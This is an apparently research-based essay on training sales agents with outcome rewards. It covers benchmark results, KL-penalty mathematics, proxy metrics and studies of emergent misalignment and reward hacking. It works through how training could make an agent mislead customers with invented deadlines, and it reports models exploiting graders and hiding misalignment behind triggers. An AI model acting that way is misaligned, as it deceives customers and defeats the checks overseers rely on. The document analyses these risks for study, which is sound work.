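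All three changes were tested on the same task at the fifth business, where outcome training added the least. But the older model played only three quarters there, and the researchers refined the instructions on that same business. Each failed quarter also counted as a $25,000 loss, so much of the gain came from avoiding failures. The gain from outcome training depends on one quarter that the untrained model failed to finish. Among completed quarters, the untrained model earned $859 more on average. The researchers' preset selection rule also favoured the untrained model, but they tested both.

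Better instructions didn't always help. The version that gained $959 from the saved mornings did worse over full quarters at the fifth business, where the average loss grew from $8,599 to $15,188. Five of its 12 quarters didn't finish, four of them because the model's output grew too long. Limiting how much the model did at once fixed this.

The researchers studied the records of the four training businesses, concluded that buyers did better when they protected every customer from the first day, and put that rule in the final prompt. The agent therefore learned from past quarters through its instructions as well as through 64 rewards.

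### Rewards that failed

The one-bit reward looks wasteful, since it treats a win by $5 like a win by $5,000. Bansal and colleagues also tried training on profit itself, starting from the same 16 mornings. The advantage was then

$$A_i=\tfrac{4}{3}\,(P_i-\bar P)$$

where $P_i$ is a continuation's profit in thousands of dollars and $\bar P$ is the average of the four. A continuation that ended in a software error, such as a badly formed command, scored about −65. If one continuation crashed and the other three lost $20,000 each, the three survivors would each get an advantage of +15, however badly they had bought. In the group shown earlier, the best buyer would have received only +0.7.

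Training therefore rewarded almost any output when another one crashed, even a very long one that had barely avoided crashing. Over the first four updates, the share of continuations that finished fell from 100% to 69%, compared with 94% under the one-bit reward. This explanation for the drop is plausible but unproven, because the two methods also calculated advantages differently. The failure has more to do with the size of the crash penalty than with using profit as a measure, and a smaller penalty might have worked.

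*StoreBench* had the opposite problem. Raghuvanshi and colleagues originally gave every loss-making shop a zero for business performance. Their untrained model almost always lost money, so the attempts in a group scored alike. The model had nothing to learn from until the researchers changed the reward to rank losses by size. Although a coarse reward can remove harmful extremes, it can also hide the only differences between a weak agent's attempts.

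In the earliest attempt in SMB Bench, Bansal and colleagues used a proxy metric that scored each morning's onion order against the fixed rule's, which gave quick feedback on one decision. This training raised proxy scores but lowered the 90-day profit, and the higher scores didn't carry over to other businesses. Onions share trucks, storage and cash with everything else, so a larger onion order can look right by itself but use up money needed for tomatoes. Some early versions trained on single decisions ordered so much that the warehouse refused up to 306 cases in a quarter.

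Copying successful buyers failed too. The researchers trained an older Qwen model to imitate 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable recorded quarters. The model broke down before the end of the test in 17 of 24 tests and never beat the recorded buyer. The records lacked the original models' private reasoning, so the model had learned a rapid sequence of actions without the reasoning that kept track of them.

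### A learned goal or a steadier habit?

The behaviour that changed most was one the prompt asked for, and a few words in the prompt could change it a great deal. The test instructions told the agent to protect every customer on the first morning and said that the leading buyers seldom switched protection off. Training had used a softer version that allowed an exception when local prices made protection clearly uneconomic. At the fifth business, restoring that exception brought back item-by-item switching and 456 kg of short deliveries, compared with 8–16 kg under the firm wording.

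Training barely changed how often the agent recognised hidden demand, but it made the agent carry out the instructions more consistently. *StoreBench* reports a similar result. After 1,080 training episodes on shorter tasks, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model ended 72% of its test episodes in profit, up from 3%. It shipped more orders on time and handled more returns, but Raghuvanshi and colleagues found that it did little repricing or restocking, and it placed fewer purchase orders than before training. It still performed worse than a simple checklist on all 11 test tasks.

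These results are consistent with an agent that pursues its instructed goal more steadily after training. But the 64 rewards could also have strengthened a general tendency to keep customers supplied, which would be a learned goal. To find out whether they did, the researchers would have to remove the protection rule, or tell the agent to let some customers go to save cash, and then compare its behavior with the untrained model's. They don't report doing this.

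The evidence is also narrow. It comes from one simulated trade, one test business and one trained model, and that model came out of 94 experiments, 62 of them training runs. Bansal and colleagues all work at Oro AI and designed both the simulator and the training they tested in it. At the test business, even the trained agent lost money in 11 of its 12 quarters.

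## Do pretraining and instruction tuning outweigh the outcome signal?

In SMB Bench, a newer base model and better instructions each raised profit far more than outcome training did at the one business where Bansal and colleagues measured all three. We would expect this if earlier training mostly determines what an agent does. The argument for that view starts from the fact that outcome training can reinforce only what the model does. For example, if the sales agent never offers to match a rival's price, outcome training cannot reinforce that offer.

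Strictly speaking, the agent could make any offer at all. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out that a language model gives every permitted next word some probability, however small. But training can reinforce a behaviour only if it turns up while the company is recording results. If a behaviour has probability *s* in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is

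$$1-(1-s)^n$$

An offer that the agent would make once in a million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a quarter with 100,000 conversations. If it does appear, the update would favour it only if that conversation ended in a purchase.

This argument has a gap, because all of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights, and strengthening one behaviour can change others that never appeared in training. Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from outside business.

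### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only brings out existing ones. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

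Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the untrained model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to hard school problems and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems the untrained model had solved. In a separate training run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. By contrast, a model trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, beat its own base model at every number of attempts.

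NVIDIA's ProRL, a much longer training run, is the main evidence on the other side. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it as reporting sustained new successes on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, with plateaus on others. Wu and colleagues tested the ProRL models again, allowing between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Two puzzle types show how differently the same training can turn out:

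| Task | Base model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Base model, many attempts | ProRL, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 40% | 30% |

In the first, training made a rare success routine. In the second, it did that for some questions and lost others.

Training can produce real gains even when its net effect is a loss. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable during training, although losses elsewhere increasingly offset these gains. The base model may already have been able to solve some of these "unsolvable" problems occasionally, since a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success would fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. Training may therefore have made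 some very rare successes common, which for most practical purposes is as useful as adding a new ability.

The most useful attempt to reconcile the findings is *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which controlled every stage of training. Reinforcement learning added real ability only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the tasks were slightly harder than the model could already manage. Under those conditions, the gain in pass@128 reached 42%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that much harder tasks don't help because there is no success to reinforce if every attempt fails.

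Studies of models' internal workings also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features, or patterns of internal activity, whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clear by the end. It concludes that training built them from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's final outputs but left its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. Both findings could be right, because the studies examined different things.

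The sceptics are probably right about the sales agent. The gains in ability came from repeated attempts at problems that a program could mark without error. The company gets only one attempt per customer, and the result depends mostly on the customer.

### Improvement from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues found that a model improved even when they rewarded it at random. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of 500 mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on a newer competition.

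One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could do so for only 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison and found the same difference between the two model families. It also found that the instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model improved only marginally, and that the base model probably scored below its ability at the start because of a mismatched prompt format. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to answer in the expected form.

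Other researchers doubt that memorisation is the full explanation. Shao and colleagues suggested that limiting the size of each update favours whatever the model already does often, which for Qwen includes reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that its training data doesn't appear among Qwen's listed sources, and argues that limiting updates under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

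In the latest study, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) focused on the effect of the starting model by training copies of OLMo models saved at different points in their development. Two copies both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic before this training. After the same training with correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

Mao and colleagues then trained two copies on the same recorded answers with the same random rewards. One copy came from the end of pretraining, and the other from shortly afterward, when developers had begun adding curated, task-focused text. When the answers came from the earlier copy, that copy gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. These averages are modest, but they are better evidence than the later copy's best run, which went from 13.5% to 80%. That run was the best of 16, and picking it out requires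 knowing the right answers.

Even nonsense questions could help. When the prompt asked the model to solve a mathematics problem but supplied random tokens instead of one, a third copy's score rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the score never rose above 23%.

These experiments suggest that when a company trains an agent on conversions and sales rise, the conversion records may have contributed little. The company can check this by training a second copy on the same conversations with the purchases shuffled among them. If that copy changes in the same way, the agent didn't learn anything from the outcomes.

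### The tie to the reference model

The penalty for moving away from the reference model gives the argument about earlier training an exact form. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model produces reply *y*, and let *r*(*y*) be the average reward for that reply. Apart from notation, Wu and colleagues give the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

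The second sum is zero when the new model matches the reference model, and it grows as the two diverge. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

To find the best π, we add the condition that the probabilities sum to one, with a multiplier λ, and set the derivative for each reply to zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\beta-\lambda=0$$

Since β and λ are the same for every reply, solving for π(*y*) gives

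$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

A reply that the reference model would never give has a probability of zero here too, whatever its reward. For any two behaviours *a* and *b*, the odds are

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the sales agent has a misleading style, such as implying that a discount is about to end when it isn't. Before outcome training, it uses this style in one conversation out of 100, so the odds are 1:99. The misleading style converts 1.6% of conversations, and the honest style converts 1.5%. When the two styles are equally common, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.124, so after the usual division by the standard deviation, the difference in reward is 0.001/0.124, or 0.0081.

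With β = 0.01, the odds grow by a factor of exp(0.81), or about 2.2, and reach 1:44. With β = 0.001, the factor is exp(8.1), or about 3,300, and the misleading style ends up ahead by 33:1. The customers, the agent and the sales results are identical in the two cases. The table adds a tighter setting, β = 0.1, along with the invented deadline from earlier, which doubles conversion:

| Tactic, starting at odds of 1:99 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
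|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading style (+0.1 points) | 1:91 | 1:44 | 33:1 |
| Invented deadline (+1.5 points) | 1:36 | 250:1 | Practically always |

The misleading style reaches even odds when β is about 0.0018. Whether earlier training outweighs the outcomes therefore depends partly on β, which an engineer chooses.

Published experiments often use only a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, or none. Yue and colleagues left out the penalty when they compared training algorithms. When they added one with β = 0.001, the model's first-attempt accuracy stayed about the same and its pass@128 fell sharply, so the penalty didn't preserve the range of problems the model could solve. Morris and colleagues used no penalty for school mathematics and 0.001 for harder problems. A company that copied these settings would leave its model largely free to adopt the misleading style.

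A company can also unintentionally let its model drift further from the original. ProRL periodically replaces its reference model with the current model. If the example company did this every month with β = 0.01, each update could multiply the odds of the misleading style by 2.2 again, and that style would become more likely than not after six months.

### How noise changes the result

The formula gives the end point of training on true average rewards, but the company has only its records. At odds of 1:99, a quarter's records contain about 1,000 misleading conversations. Luck typically moves their measured conversion rate by 0.4 points, four times the misleading style's real advantage, so that style would look worse than the honest one about 40% of the time.

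A loose tie lets this luck through as well. If training fitted a single quarter's records completely, with β = 0.01, a typical amount of luck would multiply or divide the odds by about 25, compared with the 2.2 that the style has earned. A tighter tie shrinks both factors, so no value of β can separate the style's real effect from luck. Only more conversations can do that:

| Tactic | Share of conversations at the start | Conversations before its effect matches the luck | Time |
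|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading style | 1 in 100 | 1.5 million | Nearly 4 years |
| Invented deadline | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9 days |
| Invented deadline | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 25 years |

These figures assume that each tactic stays at its starting share and that the company already knows the ordinary conversion rate. Earlier training matters a great deal in the last two rows. The same tactic with the same effect takes nine days to stand out if the agent already uses it occasionally, and 25 years if it almost never does. The first row also favours earlier training, but there the agent uses the misleading style often enough and its advantage is too small to notice.

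### Choosing a goal instead of building one

The best reply to all this is that, although outcomes can only strengthen what is already in a model, a pretrained model already has what the goal of increasing sales requires. It has learned the concepts of a customer, a purchase and a target, along with ways of bringing purchases about, from sales manuals, memoirs of salespeople and novels about swindlers. Outcome training would only have to make one of the model's existing dispositions more common, rather than build the goal from nothing.

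That may require very little information. The formula for π* has the same shape as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(*r*/β) as the strength of the evidence. Moving from odds of 1:99 to even odds means multiplying them by 99, which corresponds to

$$\log_2 99\approx 6.6\text{ bits}$$

Even a disposition that started with a probability of one in a million would need only about 20 bits of information to become likely, and a quarter's conversion records could hold up to 11,000 bits.

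This is only an analogy, and it fails in several ways. The "evidence" depends on β as well as on the customers. For the misleading style, the formula gives 1.2 bits with β = 0.01 and 11.7 bits with β = 0.001, although the facts about what sells are the same. A style's probability is also not a belief about whether the style works. An agent with no tie to its reference model could switch styles completely after learning which one sells better, which is a single bit of information. And a policy gradient doesn't weigh evidence as Bayes' rule would. It provides information about a rare disposition only when the agent acts on it, so 6.6 bits can still take years to collect.

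The starting odds also rest on a large assumption. The company can count how often its agent implies that an offer is ending, but not how often a goal of making sales led it to do so. Nobody seems to have measured the starting odds of a goal in any model.

### Small updates with wide effects

If selection is enough, a tiny change to a model should sometimes alter its behaviour a lot. The 13-parameter adapter that Morris and colleagues trained is the most extreme example in mathematics. They call the method TinyLoRA. For each layer's frozen weights *W*, it computes

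$$W'=W+U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\right)V^{\top}$$

Here *U*, Σ and *V* come from the most important directions in the original weights, and each *Pᵢ* is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers *vᵢ*, which many layers can share. It can therefore make a few adjustments to what pretraining built, but it can't add anything large.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline and the test. The 15-point gain on school mathematics mentioned earlier started from 76%. In another experiment, which took its baseline from an earlier study, the same model rose from 88.2% to 91.8% with 13 trained parameters. The difference in starting points suggests that much of the first gain was in the form of the answers. Averaged over six tests, though, accuracy rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters.

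Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only its style had to change, for example toward longer answers. The differences between models fit this theory, since larger models needed fewer trained parameters and Llama models needed about ten times as many as comparable Qwen models. All of this evidence is about mathematical ability, but a company would be more worried about changes in character.

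#### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of the trained model's answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned, and 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks.

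In the first of two control groups, models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned. In the second, models trained on the identical insecure code also showed no misalignment on the same tests when the users in the training data had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The same code thus had different effects depending on the apparent reason for writing it.

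A very small change to a model can make it broadly misaligned. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes later work that trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All of them became broadly misaligned, and a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause this. The model's earlier state also helps determine the result. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues predicted how aligned a model's answers would be after narrow training from its internal activity on the test questions before that training.

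Adding good examples seems to help, but it can hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the figure was 22.3% when they asked it to format its answers as Python code. They also trained a model on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing poison. It behaved well until someone mentioned the sea. When a person said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its replies were misaligned, compared with none when the person was bored on a road trip.

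Training on helpful examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, a model previously trained only on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked for Python formatting.

A sales agent's records would be this kind of mixture, with a few misleading sales among many honest ones. If the misleading sales came mostly from customers who had called to cancel, the agent might learn to treat those customers badly and everyone else well. An average over all conversations could easily hide this.

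#### Anthropic's study of reward hacking

These models learned from examples of bad behaviour that researchers had written or selected. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning, which is closer to the company's situation. Their models learned reward hacking, meaning they earned rewards by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. The training resembled Anthropic's production runs, and the models reasoned in writing throughout. They also became misaligned on a wider set of tests, including simulated agent work and realistic coding sessions.

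According to Dubiński and colleagues, the usual safety training on chat conversations reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original effect remained on some agent tests. The agent tests are the relevant ones for a company whose agent handles orders and accounts.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, worked better. Developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, for example that it may exploit the grader in this exercise, and leave that sentence out when they use the model. This reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that it works because pretraining links cheating with being a bad character, and the permission breaks that link.

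Dubiński and colleagues found that after supervised training with inoculation, a sentence like the permission could bring the bad behaviour back, and sometimes a sentence with the opposite meaning did too. The problem was smaller when the model learned from its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the original permission 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, and 21.6% after training on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. But they didn't test full reinforcement learning, so how well inoculation works there is still uncertain.

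The method is strong evidence for one part of the case that earlier training outweighs the outcome signal. The hacks earned the same rewards with and without the permission, but the model generalized differently from them. As Turner argued, a reward strengthens whatever thinking earned it, and most of that thinking comes from pretraining and the prompt.

All of this evidence comes from signals far cleaner than a market's. In the fine-tuning studies, every example gave the exact words for the model to imitate. In Anthropic's experiments, a hack that fooled the grader was rewarded immediately and would probably be rewarded again. The misleading sales style adds only one purchase per thousand conversations. A small change inside the model may be enough to make that style common, but the sales records are a poor guide to that change. The invented deadline is more worrying because its reward is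 closer to a hack's in reliability.

### What does training select?

Researchers have proposed two explanations for why narrow training can have wide effects. The first, from Anthropic's post on *the persona selection model*, compares a language model to an actor or author. In this account, the language model learns in pretraining to portray a vast range of characters, real and fictional, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to.

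This fits the insecure code well. Someone who hands over dangerous code without mentioning the danger is probably malicious, while a teacher who gives it to a class is not, so the same code can suggest different characters. The explanation fits the hidden misalignment less well, though Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn "conditional personas", with one character for ordinary questions and another for prompts that resemble its training.

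On this account, a sales agent rewarded for inventing deadlines might come to act like the pushy salesmen in its training text. It could start flattering customers or arguing with them about refunds, even if neither ever led to a sale, because such characters tend to do both.

The behavioural selection model makes fewer assumptions about characters. It treats a model as a collection of patterns of thought, each active in certain situations, which gain or lose influence according to the results of the behaviour they produce. A pattern that leads to purchases gains influence whether it consists of wanting the sale, wanting a high score, or following sales habits with no further aim. When several patterns lead to the same behaviour, the model's prior inclinations determine which one prevails. On this account, flattery should fade if it reduces the company's sales and should persist only by accident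 if it has no effect on them.

The forum post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes the model as a good guide in the short to medium term, but acknowledges that it leaves out the important possibility that an AI system will reflect on its motivations and change them. For example, a sales agent that writes notes to itself about what it is trying to achieve could settle on a goal that no single purchase had selected for.

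A goal could form under either account. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how repeated training can turn a shortcut that works on one task into a general tendency to pursue whatever the evaluator rewards. The o3 copies in Højmark and colleagues' study appeared to learn something close to this tendency, which would count as a learned goal if it persisted despite contrary instructions.

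How far the persona account applies may depend on how much training a model gets. Anthropic is confident that the account explains an important part of how today's assistants behave. But it also thinks that training after pretraining may give a model goals separate from those of any character, and that longer and more intensive training may make models less like characters. Nobody knows how much training that would take, but the example company would need about 13 years of conversations to match the 5.3 million episodes used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For its agent to change that much, the company will have to reward it for something more frequent than sales.

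## Can frequent proxy metrics stand in for the outcomes?

A company can turn a late result into an early reward by predicting it from what customers do sooner. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect records of what the agent did in past conversations, what each customer did soon afterwards, and how things eventually turned out.
2. Fit a model that predicts the eventual result from the early measures.
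3. Record the early measures for each new conversation and compute the predicted result.
4. Use the prediction as the reward for that episode.

The example company could use a customer's behavior in her first week to predict whether she will still subscribe after 90 days. The agent could then learn from the conversation after seven days. If the company made the prediction from the transcript alone, the reward would be available as soon as the customer hung up.

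Economists have worked out when such a prediction is a valid substitute. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one number. This surrogate index is the expected outcome *Y*, given the early measures *S* and what was known about the person beforehand, *X*:

$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid S=s,\;X=x\,]$$

Past data supply μ, so a new experiment only has to show how an action changes *S*. The action's estimated long-term effect is the difference in average μ between people who received it and people who did not. This equals the true effect under three conditions:

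- **Unconfoundedness.** Among people with the same *X*, chance decides who receives the action. An agent that chooses its words partly at random comes close to meeting this condition.
- **Surrogacy.** The action affects the outcome only through the early measures. Once the company knows what a customer did in her first week, knowing whether the agent offered her a discount must not improve its prediction of whether she will stay.
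- **Comparability.** The early measures predict the outcome in the same way for new customers as for past ones, and the past data include customers like the new ones.

Surrogacy can fail even if the action has no effect on the outcome except through the early measure, because an unrecorded cause may influence both the early measure and the outcome. For example, enthusiastic customers tend to buy quickly and stay. If the agent talks a hesitant customer into buying, the index gives her the same chance of staying as the enthusiastic customers.

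Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them from its first six quarters, using the relationship between short-term and long-term results at three other sites. The predicted effect was close to the effect measured over nine years, and its standard errors were 35% smaller, a reduction that would otherwise have required about 2.4 times as many participants.

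The index can be more precise than the outcome it predicts because it leaves out the luck that affects people after the early measures, and a company with noisy outcomes has a lot of that luck to remove. But this works only if surrogacy holds, and Athey and colleagues prove that the company can't test the conditions if its data never show the action and the outcome for the same people.

### A discount with the wrong sign

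Suppose the sales agent starts offering a discount for the first month. New subscribers usually leave more often than established ones, so assume that 20% of new subscribers leave within 90 days, instead of the 5% assumed earlier for all customers. Assume also that everyone who buys does so in the first week. The company fitted its predictor to past sales at full price, so the predictor counts each purchase as 0.8 of a lasting customer.

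| Per 10,000 conversations | No discount | Discount | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases in the first week | 150 | 200 | +50 |
| Predicted subscribers after 90 days | 120 | 160 | +40 |
| Actual subscribers after 90 days | 120 | 110 | −10 |

The discount brings in 50 more buyers, but 45% of buyers now leave when the price goes up, including some who would have paid full price and stayed. Surrogacy fails because a buyer's chance of staying depends on whether she got the discount, so the proxy rewards the agent for losing customers.

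The company can also detect the rise in purchases much sooner than the fall in lasting subscribers. By the test used earlier, it needs about 22,000 conversations, or 20 days' worth, to detect the rise. To detect the fall directly, it needs about 356,000 conversations, which takes almost 11 months, plus the 90-day wait.

The company can check the predictor with much less data, though, by comparing how many buyers stay with and without the discount. The gap between 80% and 55% is large enough to detect with about 50 buyers in each group, and the company has that many within a week. It still has to wait 90 days, but it then knows that the predictor doesn't work for discounted sales.

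A second early measure can also help. Suppose 120 of the 150 full-price buyers leave automatic renewal on, and 90% of those stay, compared with 40% of the others. With the discount, only 70 of the 200 buyers leave it on. The predicted number of lasting subscribers is then 0.9 × 70 + 0.4 × 130 = 115, five fewer than the 120 predicted without the discount. The prediction now correctly shows that the discount loses lasting subscribers, although it still understates the harm.

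Offers to customers can backfire. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) cites a field experiment in which a telecommunications company's attempt to prevent churn increased it. The researchers who ran the experiment thought the contact had made customers more willing to switch plans and more aware of their past usage.

### Discounts at a newspaper

Yang, Eckles and colleagues used a surrogate index to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. In their first experiment, with about 45,000 subscribers, the newspaper cut the price for some of them from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The index used six months of payments and reading habits to predict long-term revenue.

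In a later comparison, the policy based on the index was statistically indistinguishable from one learned from the actual long-term outcomes. It also did better than a policy learned directly from short-term proxies. A second experiment, with about 95,000 subscribers, added other offers. The approach gained the newspaper an estimated $4–5 million over three years.

This is good evidence that a carefully fitted proxy can replace a business outcome. But the newspaper was choosing among a few fixed offers, while a sales agent can say almost anything. The newspaper's early measures also took six months to collect, twice as long as the example company waits for its churn results. And an agent may keep talking to the same customer for years, long after an eight-week discount would have ended. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* notes that earlier work on surrogates often estimates the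 long-term effects of short-term treatments, which does not cover an agent that keeps acting.

### Clicks in place of sales

The model that Meta trained on predicted clicks rewrites advertisers' text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) call the training method reinforcement learning with performance feedback (RLPF) in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*.

Advertisers on Facebook often test several wordings of the same ad. Jiang and colleagues turned these tests into about 7 million pairs of texts with the same image and target audience, and marked which text in each pair had the higher click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click. They then fitted a reward model *r* so that the probability of text $y_1$ beating text $y_2$ for prompt *x* is

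$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]}}$$

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write text with a high *r*, with penalties for long text and for moving away from the reference model.

The live test lasted ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 American advertisers and about 640,000 ad versions. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either the new model or one trained only to imitate selected ads. The new model raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.03).

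The size of the gain is uncertain. The gap was 13% without adjusting for differences between advertisers. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more ad versions, which gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from, so some of the gain may come from the larger choice rather than better wording.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that advertisers usually care about conversions, such as sales, and that they used clicks because conversions are sparse and much noisier. They report clicks, views and the number of ads, but not whether anyone bought more. Athey and colleagues use a nearly identical example to show how a proxy can fail. If past ads were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. A clickbait ad raises clicks without raising interest, so clicks no longer predict purchases as they did before. They suggest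 adding the time people spend on the seller's website as a second measure.

Other advertising companies use similar rewards. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues at Baidu (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward that includes the predicted chance that someone who sees an ad will click on it and then convert. In a live test, the actual rate was 9.19% higher than with an older production model. An imitation-trained version of Qwen had raised it by 5.25%, so reinforcement learning appears to have added about 4%.

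*AdNanny* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 671-billion-parameter model that Microsoft's Bing Ads uses for internal tasks such as writing search queries that match an ad. Its reward is the change in measures such as click rate, as predicted by existing models that stay fixed during training. The reward arrives quickly, but the credit assignment problem remains, because every output in a batch receives the same score, whether it is a good query or a bad one.

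### Combining quick and slow rewards

A company can also keep rewarding the final result and add quick rewards along the way. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) did this for a sales agent at Meituan, a Chinese services company, in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*. Their method, DuCA, gives the agent one reward for each turn and another for the whole conversation.

If the two rewards are simply added and then divided by their overall standard deviation, the larger one can drown out the smaller. Suppose the session reward has a standard deviation of 10 and the turn reward has one of 1. The standard deviation of the sum is about 10, so a good turn that should earn an advantage of 1 earns only 0.1. DuCA therefore calculates and normalises the two advantages separately before adding them:

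$$A_t = w_{\text{turn}}\,\frac{A^{\text{turn}}_t-\mu_{\text{turn}}}{\sigma_{\text{turn}}}+w_{\text{session}}\,\frac{A^{\text{session}}_t-\mu_{\text{session}}}{\sigma_{\text{session}}}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each advantage in the training batch, and both weights are 1 in the main experiments.

The turn rewards come from handwritten rules rather than predictions of sales. The rules favour replies of about 30 tokens and penalise repetition and close copying of standard sales scripts. The session reward combines conversion with a penalty for false promises and other violations. A language model judges conversion from the customer's apparent intention to buy.

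| Training method | Conversion | Compliance score | Repetition between turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.23% | 59.11 | 35.87% |
| Ordinary group-based rule | 22.88% | 65.40 | 15.29% |
| DuCA without separate normalisation | 24.13% | 64.09 | 1.68% |
| DuCA | 24.44% | 66.72 | 2.71% |

All these results come from conversations with a simulated customer, a language model fine-tuned on 10,000 real interactions. They also give little support to the idea behind the method, which is that large session rewards drown out turn rewards unless the two are normalised separately. Separate normalisation accounts for only 0.31 of the 1.56 percentage points by which DuCA beats the group-based rule. If the idea were right, repetition should have been higher without separate normalisation, but it was lower. Yang, Jian and colleagues explain this comparison by saying that the turn rewards diluted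 the session rewards, which is the opposite problem.

The paper defends the simulator by showing that its conversion rates closely matched real ones across 50 combinations of product categories and customer types (a correlation of 0.97). This shows that the simulator can distinguish easy sales from hard ones. But training depends on the simulator responding to a change in the agent's sales style as real customers would, and the correlation doesn't show that it does.

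The simulated agent also succeeds in almost a quarter of its conversations, compared with 1.5% at the example company. Normalising gives the two rewards the same variance, but most of the variance in real sales would still come from luck.

### Incentives for people

Economists faced a similar problem in studying how to pay employees whose effort an employer can't see. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) contains what economists now call the informativeness principle, under which a measure should affect an employee's pay if it provides information about their effort that the other measures don't.

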